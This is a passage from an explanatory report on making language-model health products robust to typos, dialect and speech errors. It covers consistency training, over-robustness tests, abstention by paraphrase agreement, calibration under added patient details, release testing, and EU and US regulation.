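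Native speakers wrote 1,392 starting prompts. 893 of them contained false premises or misspellings, such as missing dots on letters, words run together and dialect mixed into standard Arabic. The other 499 were moral or practical dilemmas, so more than a third of the prompts weren't about noise. Gemma 4 then wrote five variants of each prompt. After removing near-duplicates, the team kept 6,000 prompts and had Gemma answer each one, half of them with written reasoning.

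Three judge models from different families checked whether each answer addressed the question the person meant to ask. They rejected 14.5% of the answers, leaving 5,131 examples. People then checked 100 of these and found 97 correct. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 150 of the training examples are wrong.

All 5,131 examples went into the final fine-tuning run, where they made up 0.007% of the tokens. In its account of the dataset, the team reports no score for a model trained without them, and none of its main evaluation categories (Arabic, agentic tasks, English, factuality and safety) covers noisy questions, so we can't tell how much the examples helped. The same run included more than 500 times as many tokens of translation and transliteration, some of it in Arabizi, the informal Arabic that people type in Latin letters with no fixed spelling. Any improvement on messy text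 could have come from that data instead. To find out, the team would have to train one of its smaller models with and without these examples and test both versions on new questions written by people.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

Consistency training penalises a model when two inputs should get the same answer but its predictions for them differ, as *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) explains. Here, it compares the model's answers to the noisy and clean versions of a question, which fine-tuning on noisy questions does not do.

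At each step of an answer, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Let p be these probabilities for the clean question and q the probabilities for the noisy one. Training then reduces this loss:

L = L_task + λ × D(q ‖ p), where D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(t) log [q(t) ÷ p(t)]

The first term, the task loss, is low when the model gives the right answer. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a sum over all tokens t and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

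Suppose someone asks "is it ok to take ibuprofin w lisinopril", and the answer can begin only with "No" or "Yes". The model gives "No" a probability of 90% for the clean question but only 60% for the noisy one. The divergence is 0.6 log(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.31. If training raises the 60% to 85%, the divergence falls to 0.01.

The penalty is also zero when both answers are equally wrong, so the task loss has to keep them correct. The model could also reduce the penalty by making its clean answer worse. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) treats the clean probabilities as fixed, so the penalty directly adjusts only the noisy answer.

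#### How well consistency training works

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared several training methods on four small models, using reworded instructions instead of typos. A consistency penalty gave the best results on Llama-3.1-8B but did poorly on the other models. Mixing many wordings into the training data was more dependable, giving the highest accuracy on three of the four models, with gains of 1.4 to 2.6 points over training on a single wording. However, it didn't make the answers to individual questions much more stable.

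Sadrieh found a possible reason by examining how each wording would change the model during training. For 57% of the internal numbers being trained in a small Llama model, at least two wordings would change the number in opposite directions. Averaging these changes cancelled about a fifth of their strength. Sadrieh's method finds the stronger direction for each number and averages only the changes in that direction. On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation in the answers to each question.

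A consistency penalty can work without known correct answers. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question in 4 to 15 wordings, took the majority answer as correct, and trained the model to give that answer for every wording. Agreement between answers to different wordings rose by 11.62% on average and the accuracy score by 8.94%. But if most wordings of a question lead to the same wrong answer, this method trains the model to give that answer for every wording.

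Averaging the penalty over tokens can hide the most important error in a long reply. If only the dose changes in a 60-token answer, with a divergence of 3 at that token and zero elsewhere, the average penalty is 0.05. An answer with a harmless divergence of 0.1 at every token gets twice that penalty.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, try to fix this by splitting each answer into segments and giving extra weight to the one whose meaning changed most. With their method, when a Mistral model summarised biomedical articles with typos and missing words, the score for overlap with a reference summary fell by 8.0%, compared with 8.9% for an earlier method. But the earlier method's summaries of the clean and noisy articles were slightly closer to each other in meaning. None of the measures checked whether a number or a medical condition had changed,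 which was the problem the new method was designed to solve.

### Aligning internal representations

Developers can also compare how the model represents the clean and noisy questions internally, before it answers. Let h(x) be the vector that represents the clean question in a middle layer, and h(x′) the vector for the noisy one. Training reduces 1 − cos(h(x), h(x′)), which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.

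Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared this with training a model to repair the text first. They altered the instructions for three classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, but left the reviews unchanged. They chose the alterations that hurt performance most.

| Method | Relative loss, letters changed | Relative loss, words replaced |
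|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Aligned representations | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Untrained model repairs the instruction | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Model fine-tuned to repair the instruction | 3.0% | 7.2% |

The two repair methods in the table let the model correct the instruction up to five times. Fine-tuning the model on 2,900 pairs of damaged and correct text gave the best overall result, cutting the average loss by 59.2%, compared with 33.8% for alignment. But for changed letters, which are the closest to typos, asking a model without this fine-tuning to fix the text worked best. Some of the training pairs came from the same collection as the test instructions, which may have helped the fine-tuned model. None of the methods made much difference to scores on clean instructions.

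### Models that read bytes or characters

One wrong letter can change several tokens, and all these methods try to compensate for that. According to *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), changing characters altered the token sequence six to ten times as much as changing words at the same noise level, for all five types of tokenizer tested.

A model could avoid this by reading bytes, the small units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, so "ibuprofin" differs from "ibuprofen" in only one byte out of nine. The drawback is that reading bytes takes more computation. An English token averages about four letters, so the same text becomes about four times as long. Attention in a standard model compares every position with the earlier ones, so it makes about 16 times as many comparisons. Hindi letters take three bytes each, so Hindi text becomes longer still.

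Some researchers keep the tokens but add information about their spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) combines each token's usual list of numbers with one calculated from its first 16 bytes. This improved general test scores in models with 40 million to 800 million parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) tested a similar idea in a model with 124 million parameters, using 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts. Typos changed this model's predictions less than an ordinary model's, but both models failed when the typo was severe and they hadn't learned the relevant fact.

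These models are much smaller than those in commercial chatbots, so the results don't show whether a leading model would benefit. A developer would have to make this change before the main training, because an existing model has learned to work with its own tokens.

A less drastic option is to choose a different tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that split them into smaller pieces. Medical tokenizers that keep "ibuprofen" whole may share this weakness.

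### Why retraining failed in HIVE

Hu and colleagues tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to handle spoken phrasing. They had the model answer the clean questions, kept only its correct answers, and trained it to give those same answers to the spoken versions. For this training, they changed only an adapter, a small set of numbers added to adjust the model, and left the original numbers fixed.

| Version of the model | Clean questions | Conversational speech | Prepared speech |
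|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Strong adapter | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Weak adapter | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Weak adapter with aligned representations | 60.2% | 56.5% | 58.2% |

The strong adapter closed the gap between clean and conversational questions mostly by making answers to clean questions worse. Accuracy rose 1.1 points on conversational questions and fell 2.9 points on clean ones. If a product received only these two kinds of question, nearly three-quarters would have to be conversational for the adapter to increase the number of correct answers. The weak adapter did little harm to clean questions but didn't help with spoken ones. Penalising attention to fillers such as "um" made no difference.

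Hu and colleagues conclude that lightweight training can't remove the harm from noisy input. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers one model and two styles of speech. They didn't try training the model to handle typing errors.

#### Why other studies had better results

Adapters can't be the whole explanation, because Alajrami and colleagues used them too. But they had 122,806 examples, while HIVE has at most 200 questions per benchmark, and Hu and colleagues discarded those that the model got wrong. Alajrami and colleagues also started with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they could introduce the noise as part of that training. Hu and colleagues adjusted a finished assistant, whose existing abilities a strong adapter could easily disturb.

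The kind of noise also matters. A misspelled instruction usually has an obvious correction, which the model can learn to make. In a rambling spoken problem, every word may be correct, but the model has to work out which facts belong together. Training on correct final answers may not teach it to do that.

The successful studies also used easier tests. The model only had to choose a label in the sorting tasks and pick from a list of answers on the general knowledge exam. HIVE includes maths and programming, where the model has to write its own solution and where spoken phrasing reduces performance most.

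The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The 59.2% cut was a fall in average loss from about 12.6% to 5.1%, on instructions chosen to hurt performance. On the general knowledge exam, noisy training added at most 1.4 points. Such small gains could still be worthwhile if accuracy on clean questions holds up. For ordinary typing errors, though, letting the model think before answering recovered most of the loss in HIVE without retraining.

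### Over-robustness

A model can become over-robust, meaning that it gives the same answer to two questions when a small difference between them should change the answer. For example, "Can I take ibuprofen if I'm on lisinopril?" and "Can I take ibuprofen if I'm not on lisinopril?" differ by one short word, and questions about 5 mg and 50 mg of the same medicine may differ by only one digit.

Careless training data can teach a model to ignore words that change the answer. If a program deletes words from questions at random but keeps the original answers, some questions will lose a "not" and be paired with the wrong answer. Alajrami and colleagues deleted a quarter of the words in some instructions and noted that their changes didn't always preserve meaning. They also trained a small Llama model on instructions with all the words shuffled, and it did slightly better on clean maths questions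 than a model trained on the normal wording. They suggest that the model may have relied less on the exact wording and more on the rest of the example. That could help with a badly phrased request, but the answer to a question about medicines may depend on the exact wording.

The Jais example shows that a model trained to correct mistaken words could easily learn to change correct ones too. It should read "hunter" as "fasting" when the question is about physical benefits, but not when someone is asking about a hunter.

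#### How to detect it

Ordinary robustness tests can't detect over-robustness because they only check whether the answer stays the same. A model that gave the same reply to every question would pass. Testers also need questions for which the right answer changes.

For each clean question, the tester writes two more versions. One contains harmless noise, such as "ibuprofin", and has the same answer. The other has a small change that makes a different answer correct, such as a new dose or an added "not". The tester then runs all three versions before and after training. The results might look like these invented figures for 100 questions:

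| Version of the question | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless noise, same answer | 88 | 94 |
| Small change, different answer | 91 | 79 |

The first two rows suggest that the training worked, but the third shows that the model now gets 21 of the changed questions wrong, up from 9. The tester should read those 21 replies. If most of them repeat the answer to the original question, the model has stopped responding to the change. Some tests should combine both kinds of change, since a person who misspells "ibuprofen" may also write "not".

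HIVE includes a simple check of this kind, which rearranges the options in a multiple-choice question so that the correct letter changes. Average accuracy changed by less than a point, so the models generally followed the new order. But Hu and colleagues report this only for models without adapters, and a moved answer is much easier to notice than an added "not". Neither Alajrami and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues report an over-robustness test on the models they trained.

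A developer can train the model on the same pairs, so that the training data includes both small differences that change the answer and small differences that don't. Training pairs must be separate from test pairs. A consistency penalty should apply only to versions of a question that have the same answer, and a person should check any that involve doses, negation or the names of medicines.

Some messages fit neither group. For example, "im now taking lisinopril" and "im not taking lisinopril" differ by one letter, and either could be a typo for the other. The model shouldn't be trained to always pick one reading, so the training data should also include examples where the right response is to ask which one the user meant. Many of the Jais team's unused examples of ambiguous misspellings would work for this.

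## Testing a product and deciding when it should not answer

Correcting questions, asking users what they meant and retraining models can all reduce the errors that input noise causes, but some wrong answers will remain. Developers can limit the harm from these through abstention, which means having the product decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, when the answer is too uncertain. The model's confident tone does not indicate how certain an answer is, so the product needs another measure of uncertainty.

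### Abstention by agreement

One method checks whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes.

1. A model rewords the user's question k times.
2. The answering model replies to each version separately.
3. Another model groups the replies by meaning, so that "avoid it" and "best not to" count as the same answer.
4. The product divides the size of the largest group by k. If this agreement score reaches a set threshold, the product sends a reply from that group. Otherwise it abstains.

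Here is how this might go for "can i take ibuprofin w lisinopril, bp been high", with five rewordings and invented replies.

| Rewording | Reply in brief | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril? My blood pressure has been high. | Not until a pharmacist agrees | Hold off |
| I take lisinopril and my blood pressure has been high. Is ibuprofen OK? | Avoid it, and ask about paracetamol | Hold off |
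| Is it safe to add ibuprofen to lisinopril when my BP has been high? | Best not to | Hold off |
| My BP has been high. Can I have ibuprofen while on lisinopril? | Check with your doctor first | Hold off |
| Are ibuprofen and lisinopril OK together? BP has been high. | A dose or two is usually fine | Go ahead |

Four of the five replies agree, so the score is 80%. A product with a threshold of 80% would tell the person to hold off, but one that required full agreement would not answer.

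Semantic entropy measures how widely the replies are spread across the groups:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of replies in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. In the example, H = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits. H is zero when all five replies agree and 2.32 bits when all five differ. Semantic entropy also separates cases with the same agreement score. When three replies agree, it is 0.97 bits if the other two share a different answer and 1.37 bits if those two also disagree with each other.

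Researchers often calculate semantic entropy by sampling several replies to the same question. This detects variation between runs but can miss errors that depend on the question's wording. Rewording the question detects both, but using five rewordings takes seven model calls instead of one. The five answering calls can run at the same time.

Both the rewording and the grouping can go wrong. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) checks machine-written paraphrases with several similarity scores, two of them based on word overlap. A paraphrase that loses the word "not" can still overlap almost completely with the original, so a health product needs a stricter check. Poor grouping can create false disagreement. In tests on medical images, *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control* (2025) found that measured uncertainty was high partly because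 some answers used "pa" and others "posterior-anterior", two names for the same X-ray view. A product that counted these as different answers would abstain unnecessarily.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

A higher threshold prevents more errors but also withholds more good answers. These invented figures are for 1,000 questions, with five rewordings of each.

| Agreement required | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
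|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 950 | 54 | 5.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 850 | 29 | 3.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 700 | 14 | 2.0% |

Requiring three matching replies withholds 50 answers, 26 of which would have been wrong. Raising the threshold from four to five withholds another 150, only 15 of which would have been wrong. Because that increase withholds 135 correct answers to prevent 15 wrong ones, it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a needless refusal. As with clarifying questions, a developer can be stricter on topics where mistakes are more dangerous.

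### When the model is consistently wrong

Even with full agreement, 14 wrong answers remain in the example. A model that has learned something false will usually repeat it however the question is worded.

Input noise can also cause consistent errors. If the rewording model reads "hydralizine" as hydralazine, it may write that name in all five versions. If the person meant another drug, five replies that are accurate about hydralazine will still agree. If speech recognition changes a child's weight from fifteen to fifty kilos, the wrong weight will also appear in every version. And if the person takes lisinopril but never mentions it, all five replies may say that ibuprofen is fine. A developer can reduce the drug-name problem by telling the rewording model to try each plausible reading of an unfamiliar word.

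*Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) shows how common consistent errors can be. Testoni and Calixto had models answer medical exam questions ten times each and converted semantic entropy into a confidence score, which is 100% when all the answers have the same meaning. When GPT-5.1 had to write its own answers instead of choosing from a list, it got 69% right, with an average confidence of 90%. Even if every right answer had a confidence of 100%, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 68%. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the same calculation gives at least 75%.

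Some of those errors may be grading mistakes, because the automatic grader and a clinician disagreed on 11% of the answers they both checked. The questions were also harder than most questions the public asks. Still, a product that relied on agreement alone would have sent many of these wrong answers to users.

### Do uncertainty measures survive a change of wording or patient?

An uncertainty measure is useful only if it stays reliable on the messages people actually send. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrases and irrelevant text had little effect on measured uncertainty, but reordering the same evidence had a larger effect. This could be a problem for a health product, because patients often mention symptoms in the order they remember them.

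The same paper compared raw and calibrated versions of its measure with the exact uncertainty, which the researchers could calculate for their test problems. The raw version had essentially no correlation with the exact uncertainty (r ≈ −0.001). After calibration, which adjusts the scores to match known results, the correlation was 0.74. A developer therefore has to use questions with known answers to set a threshold, rather than relying on the model's raw probabilities alone.

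A measure that needs less computation may work as well in some products. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. It calculated entropy from the model's probabilities for a single reply, and one entropy threshold helped find both wrong answers and answers that would change when someone reworded the question. Running the model several times didn't improve the results on images from a different site. But another model wrote the rewordings, so the study doesn't show whether the method works with typos or slang.

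#### Adding one sentence about the patient

Testoni and Calixto also tested models on 2,364 exam questions after adding a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. These details should rarely affect the answer. The table shows the changes in percentage points for four of the nine models. The last two columns are for the added sentence "The patient identifies as homosexual."

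| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy, "heterosexual" added | Accuracy, "homosexual" added | Confidence, "homosexual" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 |

The "heterosexual" column suggests that part of the loss comes from adding any sentence at all. In three of these models, confidence fell along with accuracy, so the measure gave some warning. But GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3 points while its confidence stayed the same, so a product using it would have made more errors without abstaining much more often.

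Testoni and Calixto call the overall result a "calibration crisis", citing increases of up to 32% in the Brier score. That wording is too strong for the evidence in the table. The Brier score gets worse when a model makes more errors, even if its confidence falls to match its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected score of 0.09 on questions where it is 90% sure and 0.16 where it is 80% sure. OpenBioLLM's original score was only 0.10, so a 32% increase is about 0.03.

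Individual failures can still be serious. One question described a man with signs of liver failure whose kidneys were also failing. GPT-5.1 correctly attributed the kidney failure to his liver when the text called him heterosexual, but attributed it to HIV when the text called him homosexual, though nothing in the case supported that. The model's confidence stayed high, so a rule to abstain when confidence is low would have let the wrong answer through.

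### Fixed rules and handover to staff

A developer can also write rules that run outside the model. For example, if a message mentions an overdose, weakness on one side of the body, or chest pain with breathlessness, the product shows emergency advice first, whatever the model writes. Such a rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and a tester can check exactly when it triggers. In the ChatGPT Health test, a crisis banner stopped appearing when the message included normal blood results. A rule that checked only for a mention of an overdose would have triggered either way.

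Simple keyword rules handle noise badly. A rule that looks for "chest pain" will miss "chest pian" and "my chest is killing me", but will trigger on "no chest pain". A safer product checks both the original message and the corrected one, and shows the emergency advice if either matches. This catches more emergencies but also produces more false alarms.

Because emergencies are rare, most of the messages flagged by even an accurate rule can be false alarms. Suppose a product gets 100,000 messages a day, of which 200 describe emergencies. The rates below are invented.

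| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 180 (90%) | 140 (70%) |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 1,996 (2% of other messages) | 499 (0.5%) |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 22% |

If staff spent five minutes on each alert, the broad rule would take about 180 hours of work a day, or 23 people on eight-hour shifts. The narrow rule would need about seven people but miss three times as many emergencies.

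Adding a line of emergency advice above the normal answer takes far less work than handing the question to staff, so a developer could use the broad rule to trigger the advice and the narrow one to alert staff. But people who see the same warning on every question about heartburn may stop reading it. Staff need the original message as well as the corrected version, because the correction may have removed an important detail. If nobody is on duty at night, the product should tell the person that and explain where else to get help.

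### A release test for a commercial product

Before releasing a product, a developer can test how it handles its own users' messages, although no test can cover every way of misspelling a question. The steps below combine published evidence with judgement.

| Step | Evidence | What the developer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Match the noise to the product's own logs | Strong: different typing errors cause very different losses | How many messages to sample |
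| Set separate limits for harmful errors | Strong: rephrasing raised Claude's accuracy on food questions but made it miss more unsafe foods | What counts as harmful, and how much is acceptable |
| Report results by user group | Strong for language and accent, older for dialect | Which groups to include, and how large a gap to allow |
| Test the whole product | Strong: a typo can spoil the search even if the model understands it | Which combinations of faults to test |
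| Run trials with real users | Strong: simulated patients did much better than real people in the Oxford trial | How many people, and for how long |
| Retest after each model update | Indirect: changing server settings altered some answers | Which updates need the full test |
| Monitor after release | Indirect: users let most bad answers pass in one small study | When to withdraw an update |

To match the noise in real use, the developer draws a random sample of recent messages and counts each type of noise. Reviewers write a clean version of each message and list what a safe answer must include. For voice products, the sample has to include recordings, because a transcript may not show speech recognition errors. Logs contain little from people who gave up after one bad answer, so the developer should recruit some testers separately.

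Using logs raises a privacy problem. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, points out that people paste diagnoses, test results and medication lists into commercial chatbots, which are not covered by the safeguards for data held by Britain's National Health Service. A developer can reduce the risk by measuring the noise in the logs and recreating it in invented questions, so that reviewers outside the company never see a real patient's message.

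A test needs to be large to show that harmful errors are rare. If a tester finds none in n questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. To support a limit of one harmful error in 1,000 noisy questions, the tester would need about 3,000 such questions with no harmful errors. A limit of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000. Few companies can have doctors review that many answers, so automatic graders would have to review most of them, with doctors checking every suspected harm and a sample of the rest.

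The same arithmetic applies to each user group. Sixty answers to speakers of one dialect with no harmful errors rule out only a harmful error rate above about 5%. The test should also include questions in which a small change, such as an added "not", makes a different answer correct. It should run the clean questions more than once to measure how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

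Small losses at each step of a product add up. If speech recognition, rewriting, search and the model each handle 99% of noisy messages correctly, and their failures are independent, the whole product handles only about 96%. Testers should therefore enter questions through the same app or microphone that customers use, and check everything that appears on the screen, including alerts and links. When a question fails, they can feed the clean version into one step at a time to find where the error began.

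A new model may need a different abstention threshold even if it is more accurate, because the same confidence score can correspond to a different error rate. A new search index, speech recogniser or safety filter can also change the results. A reasonable approach is for the company to run a short test after every change and the full test whenever it replaces a main part. If another company supplies the model, the contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates.

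After release, the developer can have reviewers read a random sample of conversations each week, plus every conversation in which the user rephrased the question, a rule was triggered or the product abstained. The random sample is essential for catching confident wrong answers, which may show none of these signs. A sudden fall in abstentions can mean that the product has improved or that the threshold has stopped working, so reviewers need to read some of the answers to find out which. The developer should decide in advance what error rate would lead it to restore the previous version.

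### What the law requires as of December 2026

#### The EU AI Act

The most relevant rule in the AI Act is the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. Companies must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. They may make a system robust through backup or fail-safe plans, which could plausibly include abstaining or handing the question to staff.

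In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the robustness duty as covering unintentional problems, which they match to noise and shifting data in machine-learning research. A separate cybersecurity duty covers deliberate attacks. They also argue that the duties apply to the whole system, with each component assessed separately, and that companies should measure accuracy both overall and for the specific groups the system is meant to serve. These arguments give legal support to two steps of the release test. But Nolte and colleagues find the required level of robustness vague, and no regulator has yet set a number for it.

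Official technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one had appeared by then, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now apply from these dates:

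- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems in education, employment and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices

A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

Many consumer chatbots may not fall under Article 15. A symptom checker sold as a medical device could count as high-risk if it needs an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about their health. It mainly has to meet lighter duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI.

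#### EU product liability

The revised Product Liability Directive applies more broadly. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), it covers software and AI systems placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and a later substantial modification or update can bring older products under it. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might well count as such a change.

The Directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which would be hard for someone who can't see how the chatbot would have answered a clean version of the question. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes new duties to disclose evidence in court, and EUbusiness notes that the rules ease the burden of proof when a case is technically very complex. A company's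 own tests on noisy questions could therefore become important evidence. Reed Smith adds that companies can't exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in the terms of use wouldn't remove it.

It is less clear whether bad advice is a defect in the software. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot produces its advice in response to one person's question, and courts will have to decide whether that matters. People may still have claims under national contract or negligence law.

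#### US regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no final rule for generative AI in medical devices. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

The FDA's framework for generative AI medical devices proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that tells someone at home whether to call an ambulance could rank high on both counts, because no doctor checks the advice. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the general approach but wants the FDA to leave out software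 that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device.

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what the company intends it to do. OpenAI said ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis or treatment when it launched the product in January, though many people use chatbots to work out what is wrong with them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about a product whether or not it is a medical device, but this authority doesn't set a standard for how well the product must handle a messy question.

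#### Does any of them mention input noise?

Neither Article 15 nor the EU Directive mentions typos, slang or dictation errors, and they are not among the topics the FDA listed when it announced its paper. The closest wording is the AI Act's reference to errors that arise from interaction with people. The Directive requires courts to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. A company whose logs are full of misspellings would struggle to argue that it didn't expect them.
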